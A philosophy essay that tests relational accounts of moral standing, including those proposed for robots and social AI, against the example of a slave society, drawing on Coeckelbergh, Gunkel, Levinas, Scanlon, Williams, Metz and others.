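The farm worker who feels no appeal from his pigs has counterparts in human history. Imagine a slave society in which the law classes everyone of one race as property. Free people call enslaved men "boy" at any age, list them in ledgers beside the cattle and never eat with them. Courts don't recognise enslaved people's marriages or parenthood, so a trader can legally buy a girl of eight and take her from her mother. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), called this loss of recognised family ties "natal alienation" and considered it a defining feature of slavery. Most free people grew up with these arrangements and see nothing wrong with them, including a shopkeeper who walks past the slave auction every week and feels nothing.

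Almost everyone today would say that the trader wrongs the girl and her mother, and that this society was mistaken about them all along. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would condemn the society too, but they describe moral standing in two ways, and only one of those descriptions supports that judgment.

### Standing as something a society confers

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that moral status is "decided and conferred" according to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". They describe the status of AI systems as a "socially constructed recognition" that emerges from the relationships in which a system operates. On a descriptive reading, these are claims about how standing comes to exist. An anthropologist could discover who has it by watching how people address, feed, trade and bury one another. In the slave society, she would report that the free have standing and the enslaved,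 including the girl, do not, so the trader could not wrong her.

Enslaved people also have relations with one another. The girl's mother named her and will grieve for her. A defender of the descriptive reading could say that the girl has standing among the enslaved but not among the free. But the trader is not one of the enslaved, so this gives him no reason to leave her with her mother. If the defender replies that the trader must respect the mother's bond too, he has added a principle that everyone must respect such bonds. Kittay argued for that principle, but an anthropologist could not find it by observing this society.

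Coeckelbergh's *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010) claims that the identity of both humans and robots depends on their relations, so living with intelligent robots changes who people are. Slavery also changes people, by training some from childhood to command and others to obey. This helps to explain how an otherwise decent shopkeeper can walk past a slave auction. But every society shapes its members, so this effect alone is not an objection to slavery.

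In *On and beyond artifacts in moral relations*, Tollon and Naidoo (2021) argue that the history of slavery counts against the properties approach, which they call realism. Enslaved people in the sixteenth century had every property a realist could require for moral standing, but the law and the people in power did not treat them as moral subjects. Tollon and Naidoo add that abolition came about because attitudes changed after long struggles, not because people suddenly realised that everyone is sentient.

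They are probably right about the history, but a realist can accept all of it, just as she can accept that attitudes to dolphins changed. She will say that slavery was unjust because enslaved people already had a moral standing that their treatment did not match. Someone who identifies standing with treatment cannot say this, because on that view the two cannot differ.

### Standing as a claim on us

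Elsewhere in the same chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that before we know what another being is, "we have already been called upon and obligated to make a decisive response". On this normative reading, the shopkeeper has an obligation to the girl as soon as he sees her on the auction platform, and he fails to meet it by being indifferent. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that language and technology "deface" farm animals. Ledgers and slave codes deface people in the same way.

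Levinas had experienced such exclusion himself. He was a Jewish prisoner of war in Germany, assigned to a forestry detail, and in a 1975 essay he recalled that the free people who passed by stripped the prisoners of their humanity. A stray dog, which the prisoners called Bobby, greeted them with delight each morning and evening. Levinas wrote that the dog had no doubt that they were men. He plainly did not think that the prisoners lost their claim on the passers-by because the passers-by refused to acknowledge it.

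The normative reading condemns the slave society, but it contradicts the descriptive one. If free people's responses confer standing, the shopkeeper cannot violate the girl's standing by not responding to her. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could avoid the contradiction by distinguishing the obligation that arises in an encounter from the status that a society confers, which is probably the best version of their view. But if everyone who meets the girl owes her something for her own sake, she already has moral standing in the usual sense, and the status that society confers is a social rank, which can be unjust.

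Even this version leaves the kin case unsolved, because both children in the water still make the same kind of appeal.

### Levinas's third party

Levinas might fill this gap with his account of the third party, introduced in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) and developed at greater length in *Otherwise than Being* (1974). I would have no competing claims to weigh if I had only one other person to answer to, but there is always a third party, who is also an other for me and may have claims against the first. I have to ask what they have done to each other and how much I can give to each. Levinas called this comparing the incomparable. He traced courts, laws and equality before the law to the need for this comparison, and held that people may criticise these institutions in the name of those they fail.

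When a slave trader buys a girl from her owner, the two men may treat each other honestly and courteously, but the girl is a third party to their bargain. A law that considers only the buyer and the seller leaves her out of the comparison that laws are supposed to make. Responsibility also extends to third parties we never encounter directly, since Levinas held that the person in front of me always brings everyone else into view. A shopkeeper therefore has some responsibility for the people who grow his sugar, though he will never meet them.

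Levinas seems at one point to make room for partiality as well. He wrote that a just society makes no distinction between people who are close and people who are far away, but that nobody in it can pass by the closest person. In his sense, however, anyone who confronts me is close, and he denied that this closeness depends on biology. In a 1982 radio discussion, he described the other as the neighbour, "who is not necessarily kin, but who can be". A parent may therefore count her child among those who have a claim on her, but this does not give the child priority.

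A passage on fatherhood in *Totality and Infinity* is more helpful. Levinas wrote there that a father's love singles out each child as if it were the only one. This describes well what parents feel and could be developed into a defence of parental partiality, but Levinas used it to explain how people can be unique and still be equals, as brothers are.

The third party therefore gives Levinas a reason to demand that people compare claims fairly, but no account of which considerations may decide between them. He could object that a rescuer who chooses by race treats the swimmers as specimens of a type, whereas a parent responds to a particular child. That difference is real, but the parent knows the child through their years together, and Levinas's account of the face leaves out such shared history.

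### Relativism and the replies to it

Critics of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel mostly target the descriptive reading and usually call its defect relativism. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, warns that the relational turn has "highly problematic consequences". Tollon and Naidoo take up his complaint that "anything goes", using the example of their own love of printed books. They think people should treat books with care, but it does not follow that a book has moral standing. Müller worries that too many things will count as having moral standing, whereas in the slave society too few people do. Both problems arise because, on the descriptive reading, a society's responses cannot be mistaken.

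Mosakas is more concerned with authority. He says that people who have no central moral properties or principles to guide them will get "bogged down in a sea of relative judgements" (quoted in Barrow 2022, *Thinking unwise*). If a neighbouring country holds that the girl is a person and her own holds that she is property, such people need some reason to treat one country's standards as more authoritative than the other's.

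Gunkel and Coeckelbergh group Anna Puzio with these two critics and say that all three worry about consistency between contexts. Suppose the girl's mother escapes by swimming across a river to a state without slavery. On the descriptive reading, she gains moral standing on the way across and loses it if slave-catchers bring her back, even though she is the same woman on both banks, with the same fear and the same daughter.

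In reply, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh draw on Charles Ess's idea of ethical pluralism, on which people share norms but interpret and apply them differently. Many disagreements are like this, as when one people honours its dead by burying them and another by burning them. But a slaveholder could say that he too believes in respecting persons and merely interprets "person" more narrowly, and a pluralist who wants to reject that interpretation needs a reason.

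Barrow, following Mosakas, doubts that Gunkel can provide a criterion for ranking interpretations. Pluralists usually accept several basic values, while Gunkel rejects any criterion fixed before our relations with others. If he adopts one, he gives up that position, and if he does not, he is left with relativism. Barrow is right that citing pluralists does not show how Gunkel can be a pluralist himself.

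Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who thought relativism meant that people have to establish standards "cooperatively" and keep renewing them. This is a more promising basis for condemning the society, because nobody invited the enslaved to help establish the standards they live under. But the slaveholders did cooperate with one another. To object, one has to hold that everyone who must live under a standard should have a say in it, and this society's practice does not include that principle.

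Coeckelbergh replies that moral status, once established through words and practices, becomes a social fact. It does not depend on what any individual believes or wants, and within a linguistic community only some statements about status make sense. This is a good answer to the worry that each person could decide privately who counts. However, it makes the slave society harder to criticise, because slavery there is as firm a social fact as money. An abolitionist who calls the girl his sister sounds absurd to his neighbours. Coeckelbergh can explain how such declarations may change a society if enough people repeat them, but his theory applies equally well to a judge who declares the girl to be property, since the judge is also creating a status with words.

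Coeckelbergh adds, as a pragmatist, that moral status is a problem for people to resolve in a social situation, not something in an eternal realm of values. But slavery is a problem for the enslaved and convenient for many of the free, so one still has to decide whose problem to solve. Rosi Braidotti's perspectivism, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also cite, helps somewhat. She thinks that people always speak from a particular bodily and social position, and that an account of their views should include how much power they have. An account of slavery from the owner's position would then be badly incomplete without the girl's experience. But the owner also has an embodied point of view. The reason to give the girl's more weight is that she suffers, or that he has taken her freedom.

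### Mutual recognition as a standard

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also claim that their approach helps people challenge colonial and patriarchal power by replacing "domination based on one-way imposition" with mutual recognition. If relations ought to involve mutual recognition, slavery is obviously wrong. But slavery is a relation too, often close and lasting, in which people's roles are easy to observe. The fact that people stand in relations therefore gives no reason to prefer recognition to domination, and anyone who does prefer it is using a standard to judge relations.

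One could argue from Hegel that the standard comes from the relation itself. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he described a master who wants recognition from another self-conscious being but gets it only from a slave, whose opinion he does not respect. If all masters were in this position, slavery would defeat the master's purpose. Patterson objected that real slaveholders could get the honour they wanted from other free people, so the owner who sells the girl may be satisfied with his neighbours' good opinion.

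Mutual recognition is therefore an independent standard, but it is still relational in content, since it requires a certain kind of relationship. A relational theorist could reasonably say that ties create many duties, provided that nobody dominates anyone else. It is harder to specify who is entitled to mutual recognition, and Midgley's choice between existing bonds and the ability to form them arises again here. A standard based on existing recognition excludes the girl, while one based on the ability to recognise others includes her only because of a capacity she has. The second standard would also exclude her newborn brother, who does not have that capacity yet, and a pig, which will never recognise a farmer as an equal. This would be a strange result for Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who wanted a more inclusive approach than Singer's.

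### Judging relations by power and violence

Tollon and Naidoo make a more detailed proposal. They want to keep Coeckelbergh's attention to history and social relations but avoid his relativism by asking which relations are violent. They draw on Jacob Maze's combination of Hannah Arendt's and Michel Foucault's work.

Tollon and Naidoo define power as strategic action by which someone tries to control a situation. Power exists only between people, so nobody can own it like a tool. It is not always bad, and it requires that the person under control could resist. When resistance becomes impossible, power becomes violence, which restricts or destroys someone's potential to act otherwise. Foucault's example is a slave in shackles, who is no longer in a power relation with his master. Tollon and Naidoo conclude that violent relations are impermissible, as are relations that arise out of violence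 or make future violence possible. They can therefore also condemn what slavery leaves behind, such as a segregated town whose founders were slaveholders.

This improves on the descriptive reading in two ways. It gives a reason to condemn the slave society even if everyone with a public voice approves of it. It also allows for mistakes, since Tollon and Naidoo stress that people often fail to notice power and may have to study a relation from outside to see it.

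If violence begins only where resistance is impossible, much of slavery was power rather than violence, because many enslaved people resisted by working slowly, breaking tools, running away or rebelling. Tollon and Naidoo sometimes define violence instead as a severe restriction of the capacity to resist, which covers slavery much better. But a father who carries a screaming toddler out of the road also leaves her no way to resist, and he does nothing wrong. To distinguish him from a slave trader who takes a child, one has to consider what each is doing to the child and whether it is for her good.

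The criterion also does not explain who has standing. Tollon and Naidoo use it to condemn sex with a robot built to signal refusal, because the act imitates the rape of human beings and may affect how people treat one another. That is a sensible reason, but it does not imply that anyone wrongs the robot. They admit that their account "may not conclusively provide a basis for moral concern". A shackled woman has lost the ability to do what she chooses, but a car with a clamped wheel has not, because it never chose anything. The natural explanation is that the woman has a will of her own.

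Some exclusion also involves no attempt to control anyone. Suppose the slave society frees its slaves, drives them over the border and never thinks of them again. Driving them out is violent. But if a famine strikes them fifty years later and their former masters' grandchildren refuse to send any surplus grain, the grandchildren are not controlling the starving people. Tollon and Naidoo could object to the refusal by tracing the famine to the expulsion, but not if the famine was due only to bad weather.

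The race case is similar. A rescuer who saves the white stranger is not trying to control the Black one, just as a parent who saves her own child is not trying to control the other child. The criterion therefore gives no reason to judge the two rescuers differently. It explains well why nobody may own another person, but it does not explain which people one may favour.

### Who judges, and who can be wrong

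Barrow and Sætra object that the relational approach leaves humans in charge. Gunkel had criticised earlier philosophers for making humans both "judge and jury" of who counts, but Barrow answers that Gunkel does the same, because a human still assesses each relationship case by case. Coeckelbergh himself had noticed this tension in a review of one of Gunkel's books. Sætra complains that relations with robots are one-sided, whereas care ethicists who write about animals expect some mutuality.

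In the slave society, this objection applies to the free, since the "we" who respond to others are in practice the people who write the laws. Sætra describes two forms that a relational view of robots could take. In the first, a woman who has grown fond of a Paro robot might have obligations to that Paro alone. In the second, people might have obligations to every Paro because they *could* become fond of any of them. A slaveholder who loves his old nurse and sells her grandchildren has acted consistently with the first form. The second would protect the grandchildren, but Sætra points out that it again bases moral standing on a property, namely a being's suitability for relationships.

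The descriptive reading is troubling because the humans who judge which relationships count cannot be wrong. Sætra asks who decides this when a castaway befriends a volleyball, as in the film *Cast Away*, or a child loves a security blanket. If there is no correct answer to find, the decision belongs to whoever has the power to make it. Having humans as judges is not a serious fault in itself, since human astronomers judge the distance to the stars and their measurements can be wrong. Sætra accepts that anthropocentrism need not be bad, and notes that some philosophers think nobody can value anything except from a human point of view.

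Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, interprets the relational view so that people can be wrong about who has moral standing. He compares standing to colour. On some theories, an object is red if it looks red to certain observers in certain conditions, so a ripe tomato is still red in a dark cellar. Similarly, a being might have standing if it would evoke moral regard in the right observers under the right conditions. The girl would then still have standing despite the shopkeeper's indifference, just as the tomato is still red in the dark.

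Köhler discusses an experiment with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Children aged nine to fifteen played with it for about fifteen minutes, until an adult ordered it into a closet. Robovie protested that the closet was dark and lonely. A person in another room was controlling it. Köhler thinks that we would feel for Robovie at first but withdraw our moral regard when we learned this, because our ability to read other minds had misfired. He therefore proposes, on behalf of the relational view, that responses count only when this ability is working properly. But then the theory depends on facts about who has a mind, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had hoped to avoid.

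Köhler's condition works well for Robovie, but it would not be enough for the slave society. As Midgley's remarks on cruelty and exploitation suggest, slaveholders were often good at reading the minds of the people they enslaved, but they lacked concern for them. A relational theorist would have to require observers who do not profit from excluding others, or who are willing to listen to those excluded. These requirements are reasonable, but they describe a fair judge, and a slaveholder will not accept that he should defer to one.

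Barrow also thinks the approach gives too little guidance, especially to people outside a relationship. Some soldiers held a funeral for their robot, Boomer, and gave it two medals. Someone who had never served with Boomer would have seen one machine among many identical ones, and Barrow doubts that a relational theorist can say who was right. Similarly, the girl's mother has every reason to keep her, but the trader, who feels no tie to her, needs a reason that does not depend on having one.

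Mosakas finds only one passage in which Coeckelbergh comes close to explaining how to apply his approach. In it, Coeckelbergh says that we must "study and evaluate" relations between humans and pigs in meat production, and compare them with relations such as those between people and pets. We could likewise compare how the slave society treats enslaved children and free ones. We would find an enormous difference, but we would need a standard to *evaluate* it, since a slaveholder could study the same facts and conclude that each child is in its proper place.

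Puzio would take relations further than Coeckelbergh does. She suggests that existing accounts are "not relational enough" and proposes an "eco-relational" approach to robots. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh place her work among relational approaches to the environment. This wider view could include people who profit from slavery at a distance, such as a shipowner or a family abroad who buy cheap sugar. That would improve on an ethic of face-to-face meetings. But the wider network also includes the banks and markets that keep slavery going, so widening the view does not by itself settle which connections people should preserve and which they should break.

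### Machines that invite a response

Social AI raises the opposite problem from the slave society, in which people fail to respond to the human beings in front of them. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) points out that companies design such systems to evoke moral responses by displaying traits and imitating interactions that matter between people. Some philosophers think that human standing derives from practices in which people come to respect one another. If machines can take part in similar exchanges, the appearance of a moral relationship is no longer a reliable guide to standing. The article concludes that we need further normative grounds to identify the relations in which people ascribe standing properly. Slavery shows the same need, since people in slave societies also ascribed standing wrongly.

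Two proposals from 2026 try to make relational judgements more systematic. *Alignment Is Not Enough* sorts human dealings with AI into four tiers, from lowest to highest: mere tools such as calculators, systems that adapt to their users, systems with which users form emotional bonds, and companions designed for deep attachment. Obligations increase with each tier, largely because of how the relationship affects the user. This makes sense as a way to protect users from companies, but as an account of moral standing it would put enslaved people in the lowest tier, because their owners used them as tools. The framework avoids this result only because it also considers capacities, such as the ability to reflect, connect with others and respond to them.

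Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, propose that a robot's standing should depend on how irreplaceable it is in a social network. They measure this by how deeply it is embedded in interactions, how much people depend on its functions and how emotionally attached they are to it. Slaveholders depended heavily on the people they enslaved, yet gave them no rights and treated them as replaceable, with a market price for a healthy field hand of a given age. An enslaved mother is irreplaceable to her daughter, but Liu and Wang's criterion protects her only if the daughter's attachment counts against the owner's indifference. The three measures don't require the owner to accept that it does.

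A critical chapter published in the same year, *On the moral status of AI entities and robots*, returns to the properties approach and emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. The mother has all of these, so on this approach selling her is wrong whatever her society thinks of her. The trader may buy her newborn son next, but he has hardly any of these properties yet, so the same reasoning gives little basis for condemning selling him.

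## Standing based on shared humanity or on the capacity to relate

A newborn boy whom a slave trader may buy is a hard case for any relational theory. He cannot yet take part in much of a relationship, and the people with power over him want no tie to him. A theorist who does not want to appeal to his properties can widen the relevant relation to cover people of every race. She might say that all human beings belong to one fellowship, which he joined at birth, or that his standing depends on whether he could have relationships, even if nobody has offered him one.

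### The tie of birth

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Roughly, this means we wrong people when we treat them in ways we could not justify to them. We owe such justification most clearly to beings with what Scanlon calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, which they form for reasons and can revise when the reasons change. Babies have hardly any such attitudes, and some severely disabled people never develop them.

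Scanlon gives two arguments for including disabled people who cannot assess a justification themselves. They belong to a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes, and they are "of human born", which he regards as a strong reason for giving them the same status as other humans. He suggests imagining a trustee who objects on their behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this trustee would ask for whatever any human being has reason to want, so far as the disabled person could benefit from it.

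McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, separates the two arguments and rejects the first, that individuals have the status of their kind even if they lack the capacities that gave the kind its status. He imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true and that all human beings deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. God has created one woman without the sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If individuals shared the moral position of their kind, God should send her to hell anyway. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by her own condition. The example is fair, because a principle that raises people to the level of their kind should also be able to lower them to it.

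The tie of birth avoids this problem because it depends on how disabled people are related to the rest of us, not on what is typical of human beings. Scanlon's theory also uses the tie only to add to the beings who count. The boy's mother can demand and assess a justification, so she has a claim on the trader whether or not he acknowledges any tie to her. But a racist could copy the argument and say that white birth is a strong reason to give an infant the status of white adults, and that he has no such reason to consider the boy. Scanlon insists that it is not prejudice to find a reason in "our own relation to these beings", but a slaveholder could say the same about white infants. Scanlon therefore has to explain why human birth creates a reason and white birth does not.

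### Appeals to humanity and appeals to race

Bernard Williams offered an explanation in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He pointed out that people accept "he's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, without asking what it is about human beings that deserves help. Racists and sexists rarely cite race or sex alone as a reason. They usually add unfounded claims that the other group is stupid, dangerous or in need of guidance. Their opponents often appeal to shared humanity. A medallion that British abolitionists distributed from 1787 showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and in 1968 striking Black refuse workers in Memphis carried signs that read "I am a man".

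The contrast is less sharp than Williams thought. Some racists offer race as a complete reason. In his speech about the tank ditch, Himmler also told SS officers to be decent and loyal to people of their own blood and to nobody else. And for centuries, philosophers and theologians who put human beings first defended this by citing reason, the soul, or the dominion over animals that God grants in Genesis, rather than simply saying "they're human". If the need for supporting claims counts against racial preference, it should also count to some extent against a preference for humans.

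Williams also denied that there is a neutral standpoint from which to rank the world's inhabitants. He argued that people can judge other creatures only by human concerns and values, even when they prize rationality or self-awareness. He imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without human beings, and thought the only question left would then be which side you are on. Singer replied that people also ask this question in wars and racial conflicts, usually to silence doubters. Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau answers, objected that Williams underestimated the similarity between speciesism and racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is.

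Williams gave a better reply than the question about sides when he remarked that human beings do not have to deal with any other creature that can "answer back" in argument. People of another race can answer back. A white man who claims to judge by white standards will hear objections from Black people in a language he understands, about matters such as promises, pain and children that concern him as much as them, so he has no separate white standpoint to judge from. This is a good reason to regard the human point of view as one that people of all races share. It gives less support to the moral standing of the newborn boy, or of a man who will never speak, since they are no more able to answer back than a pig is.

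Cora Diamond would include them without an argument of this kind, because she thinks "human being" is already a moral concept. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), she observed that we do not eat our dead, even when they died in accidents and their flesh would be good to eat. Singer's argument from suffering cannot explain this, because corpses do not suffer. Diamond holds that we learn what a human being is partly by learning that people have names and that nobody eats them. Someone who has the concept does not first identify a member of a biological species and then look for a reason to treat it well. Diamond was a vegetarian, and thought people could also come to see animals as fellow creatures.

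On this view, racism involves a failure to see other people as fully human. Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher whose work is close to Diamond's, describes a woman mourning her child. She watches a documentary about Vietnamese women who have lost children in the war, and says that it is different for them, because they can simply have more. She knows that the women belong to her species and are in pain, but she cannot imagine that their grief could go as deep as hers. An argument about sentience would not help her, since she already accepts its conclusion. The shopkeeper at the slave auction may be in the same position.

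If a society's practices give "human being" its moral content, it is less clear how to criticise a society whose practices exclude a race. Peter Byrne, who shares much of Diamond's view, says that we criticise one part of our moral life by drawing on another. For example, the American slave states refused to recognise enslaved people's marriages but tried enslaved people for murder, as if they were answerable for their actions. An abolitionist can point to this contradiction, but a consistent racist could remove it by abandoning the trials and treating enslaved people exactly like livestock, which would make the society more coherent but even worse. To say that this resolves the contradiction in the wrong direction, Diamond's followers have to hold that enslaved people are human beings in the moral sense, whatever the local practice.

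In *Humanism* (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. Setiya thinks that being human is ethically relevant, so both claims cover people born with severe cognitive disabilities. A theory of standing needs the second claim, since the trader could have a reason to care about the boy and still not wrong him by ignoring it. Insisting that the importance of humanity is basic does not help, because a racist can say the same about race. A humanist can reply that every theory has to stop somewhere, and that a utilitarian cannot derive the importance of pain from anything deeper either, but pain at least has an obvious connection with how a being's life goes. To show a similar connection for humanity, a humanist has to describe the kind of life that human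 beings share, as Diamond and Gaita do, and people of every race plainly share it.

### McMahan's objections to human fellowship

McMahan's objection about the Martian, who has no tie to a human infant, applies directly to the tie of birth. The Martian might still have an indirect reason to protect a severely impaired infant, out of respect for the humans related to the infant. McMahan compares this to our reason for being careful with other people's pets.

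A humanist can accept all of this and add that Martians would presumably have special ties to their own impaired infants, and that each species should respect the other's attachments. The human infant's protection from Martians would still depend only on respect for other people, which matters to anyone who thinks that moral standing must be universal. But the objection does little to weaken the answer to racial exclusion. McMahan himself notes that it makes no practical difference while human beings are the only moral agents. The slave trader is human, so he has the same tie of birth to the boy as every other human. He may say that he does not feel part of the fellowship, but he still has the relation that the Martian lacks.

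McMahan also doubts that shared humanity matters much even among human beings. Most people think the tie between parent and child matters in itself, but hardly anyone thinks it matters that we belong to the same kingdom as earthworms, and most liberals regard shared race as a pernicious basis for loyalty. McMahan places shared species close to shared race, a comparison that Kittay rejected. In *The Ethics of Killing*, he adds that species, unlike nationality, is not even a focus of collective identity. He says that nobody's sense of who they are owes much to being human rather than, for example, a rabbit.

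The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two replies. A humanist can say that fellowship does not require pride, because it comes from similarities in how human beings move, feel, communicate and react to one another. Or she can follow Williams and say that people lack a sense of human identity only because they have had no other advanced species to compare themselves with. Both replies are plausible. It is also doubtful that a relation gains anything when people base their identity on it. Race has given many people a strong sense of who they are because it set them apart from their neighbours, so race would do better than humanity by this standard.

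But the replies mostly explain why people favour other human beings, without showing that they are right to. If fellowship determined who counts, we might owe more to an intelligent and friendly Martian than to a human infant who never responds to anyone. Logi Gunnarson suggests that standing depends on the ability to benefit from relationships with other human beings in ways that nothing else could replace. This would leave out infants who cannot benefit at all, such as those born without the higher parts of the brain, and might include dogs, who benefit greatly from living with people. In *Permissible killing and the irrelevance of being human*, Kumar (2007) also argues that species membership can matter in more plausible ways than McMahan allowed.

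McMahan also considers the defence that partiality towards our own species does good because it makes people look after its weakest members. He answers that few severely impaired people benefit from it, while a vast number of animals suffer because people treat them as means to human ends. He is surely right about the numbers. But people could protect impaired humans without treating animals cruelly, since looking after a disabled child does not require anyone to keep pigs in crates. The comparison therefore counts only against human partiality as people now practise it.

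The dispute continues among lawyers. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) denies the charge that basing rights on species puts human beings first and entrenches their privileges, although he has also discussed how human rights might temporarily take priority. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Value of Relationships*, a response to his earlier book, objects that he has overlooked a third possibility besides attributes and species, namely that moral status emerges from our relationships. If that means existing relationships, the newborn boy still has no basis for a claim against the trader.

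### Metz and the capacity to commune

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz tries to keep what is attractive in relational theories without requiring any existing tie. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, points out that such a requirement excludes hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement, who obviously matter for their own sake. He therefore bases moral standing on whether a being is *able* to have a certain kind of relationship. He calls this view modal-relational ("modal" refers to what is possible).

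Metz takes the relationship from a strand of moral thought that is common in Africa south of the Sahara. One of its maxims translates as "A person is a person through other persons". A "person" here means someone of good character, and people can be more or less of a person. Zulu and Xhosa speakers call the quality *ubuntu*, or humanness, and on this view people acquire it entirely through how they relate to others. Metz thinks this relationship is communal and divides it into two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", take part in joint projects and coordinate what they do. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake, and are glad when the other's life goes well and sorry when it goes badly.

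For Metz, communing requires both identifying with others and showing them solidarity. Members of an orchestra who dislike one another may identify as a group without solidarity, and an anonymous donor may help people without identifying with them. Metz compares the combination to friendship, or to love in a broad sense. The opposite of communing is to define oneself against a "they", try to frustrate their aims, and treat them with indifference or cruelty. This describes apartheid, whose name means "apartness" in Afrikaans, fairly exactly.

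A being can be a *subject* of such a relationship if it can identify with others and act for their sake. It can be an *object* if normal human beings could include it in a "we", share its goals, sympathise with it and benefit it, whether or not it could respond. Beings that can be both have full moral status, and those that can only be objects have partial status. Chimpanzees and gorillas have the highest status among animals, since they seem able to sympathise and cooperate to some extent. Most other warm-blooded animals come below them, and fish lower still. A tree has no moral status, because it has no quality of life for anyone to care about. Only large differences in capacity affect a being's status. Metz compares levels of status to orbits, so a cat only slightly less able than a dog to share our lives would be pulled into the dog's orbit and have the same status.

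He argues that this explains why animals matter, why human beings matter more, and why both matter for the same reason. Utilitarians can explain why animals matter but, in his view, not why human beings matter more, while Kant cannot explain why animals matter. Philosophers who combine several grounds of standing can explain both, but only by giving up the claim that animals and human beings matter for the same reason.

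Metz's account of ability makes the theory useful against racism. Ability here means what a being could do, or what others could do with it, without a change in its nature. A man who is asleep or drunk is still able to commune, and so is someone we do not know, have false beliefs about, fear, or find disgusting. A slaveholder's contempt therefore cannot lower the standing of the girl or her mother, who are as capable of love and joint projects as he is.

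On Metz's view, a newborn has only partial moral status because he cannot yet act for anyone's sake and so can be only the object of a relationship. Metz ranks him above a fetus late in pregnancy, partly because people find it easier to sympathise with a baby who cries and looks at them. Newborns of every race have this lower rank, so this is not racial exclusion. Severely mentally incapacitated people and extreme psychopaths also have a middle status, above animals and below everyone else. Metz presents this as an attractive compromise, but anyone who thinks disabled people are others' moral equals will disagree.

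Metz's evidence for placing them above animals is that people do much more for them, which suggests a greater ability to relate to them. This kind of evidence is unreliable. Some slaveholders took more trouble over their horses than over the infants of the people they enslaved, and the same inference would rank those infants below the horses. Metz can reply that prejudice explains the neglect, but then he needs a way to distinguish neglect due to prejudice from neglect due to human nature, as he thinks may be partly the case with fish. He has good evidence that prejudice is the cause in the case of race, since people who meet across racial lines readily become friends and adopt one another's children, but the cause is much less clear in the case of fish.

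The reference to normal human beings is also a problem. Metz discusses an intelligent alien who could be friends with its own kind but not with us. He would feel more reason to rescue an alien who could befriend us, and suggests that the best explanation may be that this second alien has higher moral status. McMahan's distinction between standing and agent-relative reasons provides another explanation, which is that a human rescuer might have a reason of his own to save a potential friend even if both aliens have the same standing.

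### Rearing an infant, a disabled adult and a dog

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) ask why a baby should have higher moral standing than a dog with similar mental abilities. They answer that a baby, unlike a dog, can be the one raised in a "person-rearing relationship", and that this relationship changes what the baby's activities amount to.

Tannenbaum and Jaworska's entry on moral status in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a piano lesson. A beginner who slowly picks out a few notes is doing an incomplete form of playing the piano, rather than just pressing keys or merely playing badly, because she is working towards playing it. In the same way, an infant who plays "I smile, then you smile" with his father is following a rule in an incomplete form, because his father is guiding him towards being able to reason. This holds only if it is reasonable for the carer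 to have this end and what the infant does is a feasible means to it. Tannenbaum and Jaworska argue that if the mature capacity gives adults high standing, its incomplete form should raise the infant's standing too.

The disabled adult is a harder case. Suppose a woman has such severe cognitive impairments that she will never reason as most adults do. Her carer cannot sensibly aim for her to reason that way. However, he ought to want her to flourish, and human flourishing includes the capacities for such reasoning. He can therefore use those capacities as a standard for choosing the next best aim, such as teaching her to take turns or to choose between two drinks. If she can make progress towards that aim, her activities also count as incomplete forms of the sophisticated ones.

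A dog may learn to take turns just as well. But a dog can flourish fully without ever reasoning like a person, so its owner has no reason to judge it by that standard. Even if some unusual situation gave him cause to try to make it reason like a person, nothing the dog can do would be a feasible step towards that.

The infant does not need a carer to have standing. In Tannenbaum and Jaworska's comparison, someone can have the capacity to play a squash match even if there is nobody to play against. If the trader sells the boy to people who never smile at him, they deprive him of his upbringing, but he keeps his standing. Unlike Metz, Tannenbaum and Jaworska can also say that a severely impaired adult has the same kind of value as other adults. They acknowledge that their argument shows only that her standing is higher than a dog's, not that it is full. The argument also does not cover people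 who are conscious but too impaired to imitate any of the relevant activities.

The account distinguishes the woman from the dog mainly by appealing to flourishing. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, point out that it therefore needs a theory of flourishing, based either on the norm for a species or on an individual's intrinsic potential. They conclude that we should reject such accounts. Both options have problems. If flourishing depends on the species, the woman's standing again comes from what is typical of her kind, as in the argument that McMahan answered with his sinless woman. If it depends on the individual's own potential, a woman who never had the potential to reason may flourish without reasoning, as the dog does.

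### Whether the capacity to relate is a property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups accounts based on a capacity for relationships with those based on individual attributes, because a being with the capacity has standing whether or not it has any relationships. Metz considers his own theory relational because the capacity it relies on, the capacity to commune with human beings, includes an essential connection to other beings. He defines an intrinsic property as one that includes no such connection.

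Some abilities depend only on what a thing is like, while others also depend on things outside it. Sugar is soluble even in a sealed jar, because of what it is made of. A key's ability to open a certain door depends partly on the lock, so the key can lose that ability without changing if someone changes the lock. The ability to love and cooperate, which makes someone a subject, is more like solubility, since a person cannot lose it without changing. An infant's ability to learn from a carer appears to be of this kind too. The ability to be an object of communion is more like the key's. If a change in human nature, rather than prejudice, removed all human sympathy for dogs, they would have lower standing on Metz's theory even though they had not changed. This part of his theory is the most relational and gives the least secure protection.

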